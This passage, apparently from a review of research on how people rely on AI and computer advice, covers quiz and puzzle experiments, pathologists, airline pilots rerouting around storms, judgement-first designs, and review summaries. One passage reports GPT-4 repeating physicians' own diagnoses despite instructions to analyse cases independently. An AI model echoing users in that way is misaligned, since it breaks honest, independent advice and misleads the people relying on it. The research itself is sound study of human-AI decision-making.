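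The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message are another difficult case. Reading the other indicators would have been a small burden compared with the harm of losing a working engine. Delay is dangerous if the fire is real, which makes checking riskier, but the pilots later agreed that the message alone was not enough.

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. People answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say "I don't know". Some could also see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions the model nearly always got wrong, so that following it could not be explained as sensible reliance on a good source.

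In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added payment for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the last two experiments, one in which participants had to request the AI's answer and one in which it appeared automatically.

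| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on request: "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answer on request: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Answer shown automatically: "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answer shown automatically: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Saving effort cannot explain these results by itself, because saying "I don't know" takes less effort than asking an AI. Saying "I don't know" was also the better choice for most paid participants, since under the payment rule, answering made sense only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants who could request the AI's answer got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Paid participants without AI lost about half a cent per question.

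Unpaid participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have guessed.

Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average and got 10% of the questions right, while those without AI rated theirs at 29.6 and got 28% right.

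A mistaken belief about the AI could account for much of this. Someone who thinks that an AI is right 80% of the time has good reason to answer and to feel confident. The belief has some basis, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. If so, people chose reasonably but badly misjudged how often the AI was right. Alternatively, a fluent answer may lead people to require less certainty before they commit themselves. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations or show whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right.

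### What payment changes

Payment made people less dependent on the AI. In the experiment where participants could request the AI's answers, paid participants did so on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid ones. Paid participants also answered 16% of questions correctly, compared with 11% for unpaid ones, while payment made no difference to accuracy among people without AI. This fits the effort account, in which people scrutinise advice more when errors matter more to them, and shows that part of the problem is a lack of motivation rather than inability.

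Payment encouraged "I don't know" to a similar degree with and without AI, adding 6 percentage points with it and 9 without it in that experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected payment to have less effect when AI was available. The effect of the AI was several times larger than that of payment. In an earlier experiment, which stated the payment rule only at the start, payment did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. The sums were small, so larger ones might have more effect.

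Payment had a larger effect when people also learned whether each answer was right. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In their third experiment, with 450 people, some participants received immediate feedback, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because pay and feedback came together, their separate effects are unknown.

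Even with both, people followed 58% of the wrong advice. This figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. On a puzzle without AI, 36% of paid participants gave a wrong answer.

Following the AI may also have been reasonable. Paid participants who used it on at least two puzzles got 85% right when its advice was right and 41% right when its advice was wrong. This averages 63%, close to the 64% that all paid participants scored without it. Users seem to have lost little accuracy by using the AI, and it may have saved them some thinking, although this comparison is between different groups of people.

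### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is easiest to study with numerical estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

The mean weight of advice was 0.51, so the experts' final estimates were about halfway between their first estimates and the AI's. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Experts with more experience gave the AI less weight.

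A weight of about 0.5 does not by itself show bias, because averaging the two estimates is best when the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors. The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though they moved less, and Rosbach and colleagues see this as evidence of anchoring. But the experts could not know for certain which of the AI's estimates were worse.

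The two-week gap is also a problem because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how much the experts' estimates would have changed anyway. The study also measured the weight of advice with a formula that ignores direction. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and then answers 30% has moved away from the advice, yet this formula gives a weight of +0.25 instead of the usual −0.5.

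Some ordinary inconsistency therefore counts as reliance on the AI. A second analysis did take direction into account and gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. Even that may be too high, because an expert who looks at an image again can get closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate. The increase under time pressure may have a similar cause if hurried estimates are more erratic.

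The AI was less helpful for the decision that depends on these estimates. One form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of this threshold moved to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In 29, the AI's advice corrected an error. Experts made 19 of the harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. Their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases in each group are too few to establish a difference.

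Time pressure had no clear effect on reliance in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people. A 30-second limit made participants less accurate, but those who consulted the AI followed 72% of its wrong advice with the limit and 75% without it. This result may differ from the pathology study's because these participants had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking for advice, whereas the pathologists already had the AI's estimate in front of them.

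## Flight-planning experiments on early computer suggestions

When experts estimate a percentage, a computer's advice can only pull their answer up or down, but planning is more open-ended because the planner first has to think of the options. In the early 1990s, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy asked airline pilots to reroute flights around storms to study how a computer's suggestions affect planning. Their 1994 paper, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, reports that suggestions helped pilots find an efficient route in one case and may have led some of them to choose a dangerous one in another.

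### Three versions of one tool

The pilots used the Flight Planning Testbed, a program that showed the planned route on a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Smith, Layton and McCoy based the program's design on a study of five airline crews in a simulator (*Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*). In December 1991, Smith and McCoy expected to finish the experiment by the end of March 1992 (*Enroute Flight Planning*, 1991).

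Thirty male airline pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version of the program:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the on-request version, they could also set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
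- The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

After about 90 minutes of training and practice, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The instructions for the automatic version said pilots could accept the original route, accept the suggested one, or develop their own.

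The one weakness in the computer's suggestions was that the program treated forecasts as certain. If the forecast showed a gap between two storms, the program counted the gap as clear air, even when the storms could easily grow and close it.

The table gives the main counts from *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report to NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same 30 pilots. Pilots "tried several directions" if they worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the storms. The sketching group saw no suggestions, so its figures show how often pilots chose the same route unaided.

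| Pilots, out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: tried several directions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: went north, as the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: tried several directions | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: tried several directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
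| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: tried several directions | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Two cases with sound suggestions

The first flight ran from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. A line of thunderstorms with tops at 37,000 feet blocked the planned route, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. All 30 pilots turned north. Most of those with access to computer-generated routes took the one the computer proposed, which passed fairly close to the storm. Six of the ten sketching pilots chose a route farther north.

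Layton and colleagues traced this difference to how sketching works. Pilots who sketched had to build their routes one leg at a time. At one waypoint they had to choose between turning south towards the destination and staying north of the storm for longer. To choose, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the southern turn came to the forecast storm. They then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than predicted. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it only on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it.

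All of these routes were reasonable, so the suggestion changed how pilots planned without causing an error. Sketching also had a drawback, since two pilots left the original route later than they should have and used more fuel. The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised this would matter in case 1. They admit that, as designers, they overlooked the same uncertainty as the pilots in the automatic group.

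In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, met a solid line of storms that it could pass to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map, so they did not notice the headwinds.

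Only one of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes went south. Layton and colleagues report a significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.044). Their chi-square test is unreliable with counts this small, and an exact test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.09. Comparing the sketching pilots with the other 20 combined gives 0.03, so the benefit is probably real.

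More checking does not explain why the pilots who had help did better. Only three of the ten in the on-request group opened the wind map, compared with seven of the sketching pilots. The computer may also have suggested the better route by chance, because it searched for the shortest route and the two detours were almost equally long. Pilots who accepted its route without checking the winds made no error here, but they would have accepted a route with headwinds just as readily.

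### The poor route to San Antonio

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was harder to plan. Thunderstorms covered a large area, some reached 43,000 feet, and their movement was hard to predict. An eastern route ran between two severe storms in Texas, where summer storms can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed. A western route avoided this danger but passed through some forecast turbulence.

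The strictest settings produced the riskier route. If the pilot ruled out all turbulence and precipitation, the computer proposed going east, because the forecast showed a gap there. If he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed going west. The eastern route avoided mild turbulence but could lead into a severe storm, a risk the program left out of its calculation. The automatic version always started with the strict settings, so its pilots saw the eastern route first, which is why the researchers had chosen this case.

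Four pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group. The summary of the report by Smith and colleagues says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which is a difference of three pilots. If the sketching and automatic versions were equally likely to lead pilots east, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it.

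Pilots in the automatic group did not accept the suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten tried several directions, compared with five of the sketching pilots. The suggested route apparently counted as one direction, so the automatic group had to work out only one more. All 30 pilots also looked at the weather radar.

Pilot A9, in the automatic group, looked for alternatives but still ended up with the computer's route.

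1. Before looking at the weather, he compared the suggested eastern route with the original one.
2. He then compared the two routes on weather and sketched a western route of his own.
3. He checked the western route for turbulence and found a moderate amount forecast up to 29,000 feet, over the last third of the flight.
4. He rejected the western route for that reason.
5. He took the eastern route.
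6. In the debriefing, he said that he would actually prefer the western route.

Several others in the automatic group reasoned similarly. They generated a western route, rejected it because of turbulence, saw no other plausible option and fell back on the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of considering that the storms on either side of the eastern route might develop differently from the forecast.

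Turbulence did not have to rule out the western route. C8, a pilot in the on-request group, also found moderate turbulence on a western route he had sketched. He kept the route and avoided the turbulence by choosing a higher altitude for that leg.

The eastern route was also bound to pass a check for forecast turbulence, because the computer had selected it for having none. The pilots were checking the suggestion against the same forecast that had produced it, so they could not learn from the check that the forecast might be wrong. They needed their own knowledge of how summer storms behave to recognize that.

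One sketching pilot, S6, chose the eastern route without any suggestion. He picked one waypoint at a time, trying to keep each leg away from the nearest storms, and never compared the complete route with a western one. When planning the first part of the flight, he also looked at the forecast instead of the current weather he needed. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, that had not yet formed. Like A9, he said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

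Layton and colleagues describe S6's approach as "elimination by aspects", the psychologist Amos Tversky's term for discarding options on one criterion at a time. They see a similar weakness in the pilots who rejected the western route solely because of turbulence. People who have not seen a suggestion can therefore also judge by a single criterion and change their minds afterwards. The suggestion may have added a fallback. A sketching pilot who rejected his western route had to work out another one, while a pilot in the automatic group already had the eastern route on the screen.

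Nine sketching pilots avoided the computer's poor route, but not all of them found a good one. Working out another route was not easy. Two sketching pilots made six attempts each before settling on one. A third chose a route around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

### Why the researchers rejected "overreliance" as an explanation

The four pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route did over-rely on the computer. Layton and colleagues do not dispute this, but they object that "overreliant" and "overtrusting" are "rather shallow labels" that do not explain why pilots who looked for alternatives, and found a better one, still chose the poor route.

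Smith and colleagues describe replanning as a series of steps. The pilot notices a problem, gathers information and decides whether the problem is familiar. If so, he uses a standard response. Otherwise, he generates options, evaluates them and fits his choice into the overall flight plan. The researchers argue that an automatic suggestion affects both how the pilot generates options and how he evaluates them.

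Case 1 shows both effects. Pilots who were given a ready-made route generated fewer of their own. Because they did not build a route leg by leg, they also never needed the close-up view that led pilots who sketched their routes to question the forecast. In case 3, nearly all the pilots in the automatic group generated an alternative, so the problem was in how they evaluated the routes. They rejected the western route for its turbulence but did not examine the risk that the gap on the eastern route would close.

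Anchoring or a wish to save effort could have contributed to these choices. In the researchers' account, building a plan also leads people to look at particular evidence, which they may miss if the computer builds the plan for them. This can happen even to someone who does not trust the computer especially highly.

The explanation also affects the choice of remedy. A general warning might be enough if pilots trust the computer too much, but if they compare routes badly, it may help more to show them the best route on each side of the storm and make them choose. Layton and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest an alert when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

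The account rests largely on what pilots said while working, and a pilot can consider a risk without mentioning it. The researchers also worked out much of the detail after seeing the results. They had predicted that suggestions would reduce thinking about uncertainty and that some pilots would accept the poor route in case 3, but not that sketching pilots would fly farther from the storm in case 1 or that pilots in the automatic group would try more directions in case 3. Only a new experiment could properly test their explanations for these unexpected results.

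### The fourth case and the dispatchers

In case 4, pilots planned a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans around a single storm near Dallas. The northern route saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, about 2% of the total. But the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots normally pass a storm on its upwind side, which here meant going south. A third of the pilots chose the southern route, accepting the small increase in time and fuel to stay clear of the storm.

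Seven pilots in the automatic group took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues think the suggestion may have mattered less because there were fewer plausible routes to search. Neither direction was wrong, so even a clear difference would have shown that the suggestion influenced pilots, but not that it misled them.

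The researchers then ran the same experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and monitor flights from the ground (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). That would be nine dispatchers per version if the groups were equal.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on both the pilots and the dispatchers and concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and evaluate alternatives. A brittle system fails in situations its designers did not anticipate, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. That safeguard is weaker if the system's suggestion has already influenced how the person understands the problem.

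### Ten pilots per group

With groups this small, the percentages are very imprecise. Four pilots out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The researchers found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and their flying experience, but with so few pilots they could have missed a moderate one.

The fixed order of the cases may have made the poor suggestion more persuasive. Pilots in the automatic group had seen two sound suggestions before case 3, and some may have accepted the third because the first two were good. The results cannot separate this from the effects of the suggestion itself. The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance, since they presented the computer's route as one of two plans that pilots were free to accept.

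The experiment also cannot show whether suggestions do more good than harm overall, because the researchers deliberately included a case in which the suggestion was poor. The automatic version reduced the share of pilots choosing the inefficient route in case 2 from 40% to 0%, but increased the share choosing the poor route in case 3 from 10% to 40%. Suppose these figures are accurate and the poor route does, on average, 100 times as much harm as the inefficient one. Automatic suggestions would then be worthwhile only if situations like case 2 were more than 75 times as common as situations like case 3 (100 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4).

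Airlines have since put route suggestions into daily use. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from a program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. The dispatchers did not follow the program automatically, but the acceptance rate does not measure whether they rejected the right ones.

The experiment with pilots also provides little evidence that the timing of a suggestion matters. Pilots in the on-request group could study the weather before asking for a route, and some had already decided which way to go. Even so, their final choices were close to those of the automatic group in the first three cases. Nine pilots in each group took the computer's route in case 1. In case 2, nine in the on-request group and ten in the automatic group took it, and in case 3, three and four did. The results are therefore better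 evidence that computer-generated routes influence pilots than that it matters when pilots see them. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have needed a group that planned a complete route before seeing the computer's. Later experiments on the order of advice have made this comparison.

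## Advice before or after one's own judgement

Researchers who study the timing of advice compare two designs. In an advice-first design, people see the system's advice together with the case. In a judgement-first design, they must commit to an answer before they see the advice, and can then revise their answer.

In experiments published in 2021 and 2022, initially withholding advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But they also made less use of good advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. Newer experiments have had conflicting results on whether making one's own judgement before seeing advice reduces over-reliance at all.

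### Cognitive forcing

Judgement-first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a term from medicine for anything that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think, such as a checklist. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs its suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation. The forcing designs changed how people reached it:

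- Judgement first: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.
- On request: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs and 27% of the time in the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people working without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

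Across all questions, however, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67%.

### Radiologists who answer first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings first.

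The radiologists who saw the advice first reported 71% of the flagged findings, while those who made their own judgement first reported 65%. Nearly all of the gap came from findings that did not need urgent care. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

The table compares accuracy in the two experiments. For the X-rays, the first two columns cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree, and the last column covers all findings.

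| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, suggestion at once | About 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Meals, forcing designs | About 67% | 27% | 57% |
| X-rays, advice-first | 96% | 62% | 91% |
| X-rays, judgement-first | 94% | 66% | 90% |

When the radiologists made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, their accuracy was 2 points lower where the AI was right and 4 points higher where it was wrong. If these differences are real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of findings. But there were so few radiologists that both differences could be due to chance. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

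The judgement-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They should probably have revised more. They were right on 90% of findings, the AI was right on 94%, and the two agreed on 89%. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. These figures therefore imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for the advice-first radiologists, so both groups under-relied on the AI.

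### How accuracy can stay the same

Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions, as the earlier example shows. In it, the person alone is right 70% of the time and the system is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 56, only the person is right in 14 and only the system is right in 24. The numbers of cases in which the person follows or rejects the advice are invented.

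| | Advice-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice, out of 14 cases | 10 | 4 |
| Over-reliance rate | 71% | 29% |
| Rejects right advice, out of 24 cases | 4 | 10 |
| Under-reliance rate | 17% | 42% |
| Right in the end, out of 100 cases | 80 | 80 |

A person who answers before seeing the advice keeps six right answers that the advice would have made wrong, along with six wrong answers that it would have corrected. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report that it had fallen by more than half.

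Which order gives more accurate decisions depends on how accurate the system is. If the system is right 90% of the time and people respond at the same rates, accuracy is 87.5% with advice-first and about 84% with judgement-first. If the system is right only 70% of the time, the figures are 72.5% and about 76%. Judgement-first therefore helps most with weak systems, and reduces accuracy more as systems improve. It can still be worthwhile with a good system if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

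### Defending or abandoning the first answer

The radiologists' reluctance to revise has several possible causes. Fogliato and colleagues point to research on sunk costs (people value a decision more once they have put work into it) and confirmation bias (people favour evidence for what they already believe). They also cite a finding that people feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the outcome. A radiologist who has finished with an image also has to reopen the case to consider the AI's view.

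Two experiments from 2026 suggest that committing to an answer before seeing advice can have the opposite effect. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict from university records whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Of the 298 people who completed the task, 152 saw the AI's prediction immediately and 146 had to make their own choice first.

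The judgement-first group was significantly more likely to accept the wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people who saw the advice immediately accepted half of the wrong predictions, the judgement-first group would accept about 61%. The judgement-first group also changed their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, far more often than the radiologists did.

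Spillner and colleagues had no initial answers from the advice-first group, so they counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as over-reliance. This count includes mistakes people would have made without advice, but random assignment should make these about equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to advice. Trying a hard case alone may also have lowered their confidence. All participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on the particular students those predictions were about. Participants also received a flat £3, which gave them no financial reason to be careful.

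In the other experiment, reported in *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 participants worked on two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. Participants with access to ChatGPT could click on up to three prepared questions about each puzzle, and ChatGPT always answered correctly.

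| | Answers right | Average number of prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 33% | – |
| ChatGPT available at once | 49% | 0.63 |
| Chance to answer alone first | 67% | 1.33 |

People in the last group got only 38% right on their first attempt, so most of their advantage came after ChatGPT became available. Here the judgement-first order reduced under-reliance. Seeing the same puzzle again with an offer of help may have made people suspect that their first answer was wrong. People could also skip the first attempt, so the design did not strictly require them to judge first. Because ChatGPT never made a mistake, the experiment cannot show how the order affects over-reliance.

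Differences in expertise may explain the conflicting results. Radiologists have good reason to trust their own reading of an X-ray, whereas people predicting the futures of students they don't know have little reason to trust their own predictions. None of these experiments compared experts and lay people on the same task, so this explanation is a guess.

### A trial with physicians and a language model

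In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared giving physicians AI advice before and after they made their own diagnoses. Between December 2024 and January 2025, seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis.

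Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, using ordinary medical references, and then pasted those answers into the system with the case.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the model's analysis | 75% |
| Judgement-first, final answers | 82% |
| Advice-first, final answers | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The advice-first group's 3-point advantage could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Advice-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

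Unlike the radiologists, the physicians who judged first were willing to revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. One reason may be that the model gave arguments and criticised their answers, while the radiologists saw only flags and probabilities. The physicians had also volunteered for a trial of AI, and most already used such tools.

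The trial revealed a problem that other judgement-first experiments could not, because their systems never received the person's answer. When GPT-4 received the physician's answers with the case, it tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of judgement-first cases and 3% of advice-first cases. A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first, so designers could have the model complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

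Everett and colleagues did not deliberately insert errors into the model's advice, so their trial provides little evidence about over-reliance. It does suggest that when a model outperforms physicians working alone, asking them to answer before seeing its advice does not clearly improve accuracy.

### Time and goodwill

Making a judgement before seeing advice adds less time than one might expect. The radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image in either order. In the experiment on student records, the judgement-first group took 16.4 minutes and the advice-first group 13.8, or about 10 seconds less per student. The judgement-first physicians took 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became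 statistically significant.

Users' opinions of the system may suffer more. Radiologists who answered first found the AI helpful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the advice-first group, although with so few participants this difference was not significant. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI made them faster, the answer-first group gave an average rating of 2.5 and the advice-first group 4.2. The AI could hardly speed up the answer-first group, since its advice arrived after they had finished the work. Some radiologists also complained of losing time looking for flagged findings that they eventually decided were not there.

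Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that the more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its suggestions were wrong. Users may therefore prefer designs that let them accept errors comfortably. But asking users for their own judgement first does not always put them off. In the trial with physicians, at least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

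### Order, delay and writing

Requiring people to answer before they see advice changes the order of work, delays the advice and puts their answer on record. Any of these could affect how people use the advice, and most experiments cannot separate their effects.

Buçinca and colleagues compared judgement-first with two other forcing designs. One made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the other showed it without a wait, but only on request. Neither required people to answer first. Both reduced over-reliance about as much as judgement-first did, with no significant differences between the three. People may therefore benefit from a delay, or from having to ask for advice, without first committing to an answer. However, an average of fewer than 50 people used each design, too few to rule out moderate differences.

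In the trial with physicians, both groups had to write the same kind of answer, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of order. However, the model received the physicians' answers in only one group, so order was not the only difference between the groups.

Written justification can also help when it comes after the advice. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a university data science course. Students drafted a short research proposal and then received eight suggested revisions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source. All the students saw the suggestions before deciding whether to accept them, but some had to justify each decision in writing.

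| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No justification required | 65% | 81% |
| Written justification required | 41% | 86% |

The gap between these students' acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions widened from 16 points to 45, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more sceptical. This is a better result than in the worked case above, where people avoided bad advice only by rejecting good advice as well.

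The effect may come from the extra time that writing takes rather than from the writing itself, and Tao and colleagues say their design cannot identify the mechanism. Many of the justifications were superficial. The students had also just written the proposals, so they knew the material before they received advice. People who have to justify decisions about an unfamiliar case might gain less.

Forcing people to think does not always reduce bias from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to do so. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that such people gained less from forcing, but only on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement. When the AI was wrong, their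 success rate in finding the right ingredient rose from 9% to 26%, almost as much as among people who enjoy mental effort (8% to 29%).

To separate the three influences, researchers could show one group the advice immediately, make a second group wait for as long as people usually take to answer, and have a third group record their own answer during the same wait. If the second and third groups did equally well, a delay alone would be enough, and designers would not need to make users answer twice.

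### Summaries that come before the evidence

Order can matter even when nobody has to commit to an answer, because advice may come before or after the evidence it is based on. Amazon, for example, provides AI summaries of customer reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied the influence of such summaries in an experiment with 278 people, who rated four products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy.

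1. Participants read the product description and rated the product on a five-point scale.
2. They read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, then rated the product again.
3. They read whichever of the two they had not yet seen and gave a final rating.

The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each, and paired these with positive or negative reviews. As a result, the summary and the reviews contradicted each other half the time.

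The AI summary moved people's attitude to the product about 0.9 points toward the view it expressed when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. A general tendency to stick with first impressions cannot fully explain this, because it would also have weakened the reviews when they came second. People who have just read several customers' accounts may see little reason to defer to a summary of them. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

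Participants were not fully aware of how much the AI summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases. People who say they discount AI advice may therefore still be following it.

Placing a summary below the reviews would reduce its influence without requiring anyone to answer twice. It is unclear whether this would improve decisions, because the products had no correct rating. A summary of hundreds of reviews could also be a better guide than the four a shopper happens to read.

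### Advice that arrives after the decision

In an emergency, clinicians may reach a decision before a system has enough information to recommend one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 35 clinicians who treat serious injuries. They listened to reports of about 90 seconds each on 12 injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the report ended. For six of the children, a simulated AI gave a recommendation on each decision when the report ended, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

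In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation (33%), the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In many others, the clinician was still working on the case but had already chosen an answer. Clinicians were not required to choose before seeing the recommendation, but the pace of the task meant that they often did.

| Answer before the recommendation appeared | Recommendation | Kept the answer | Changed it |
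|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 51 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 29 | 2 |

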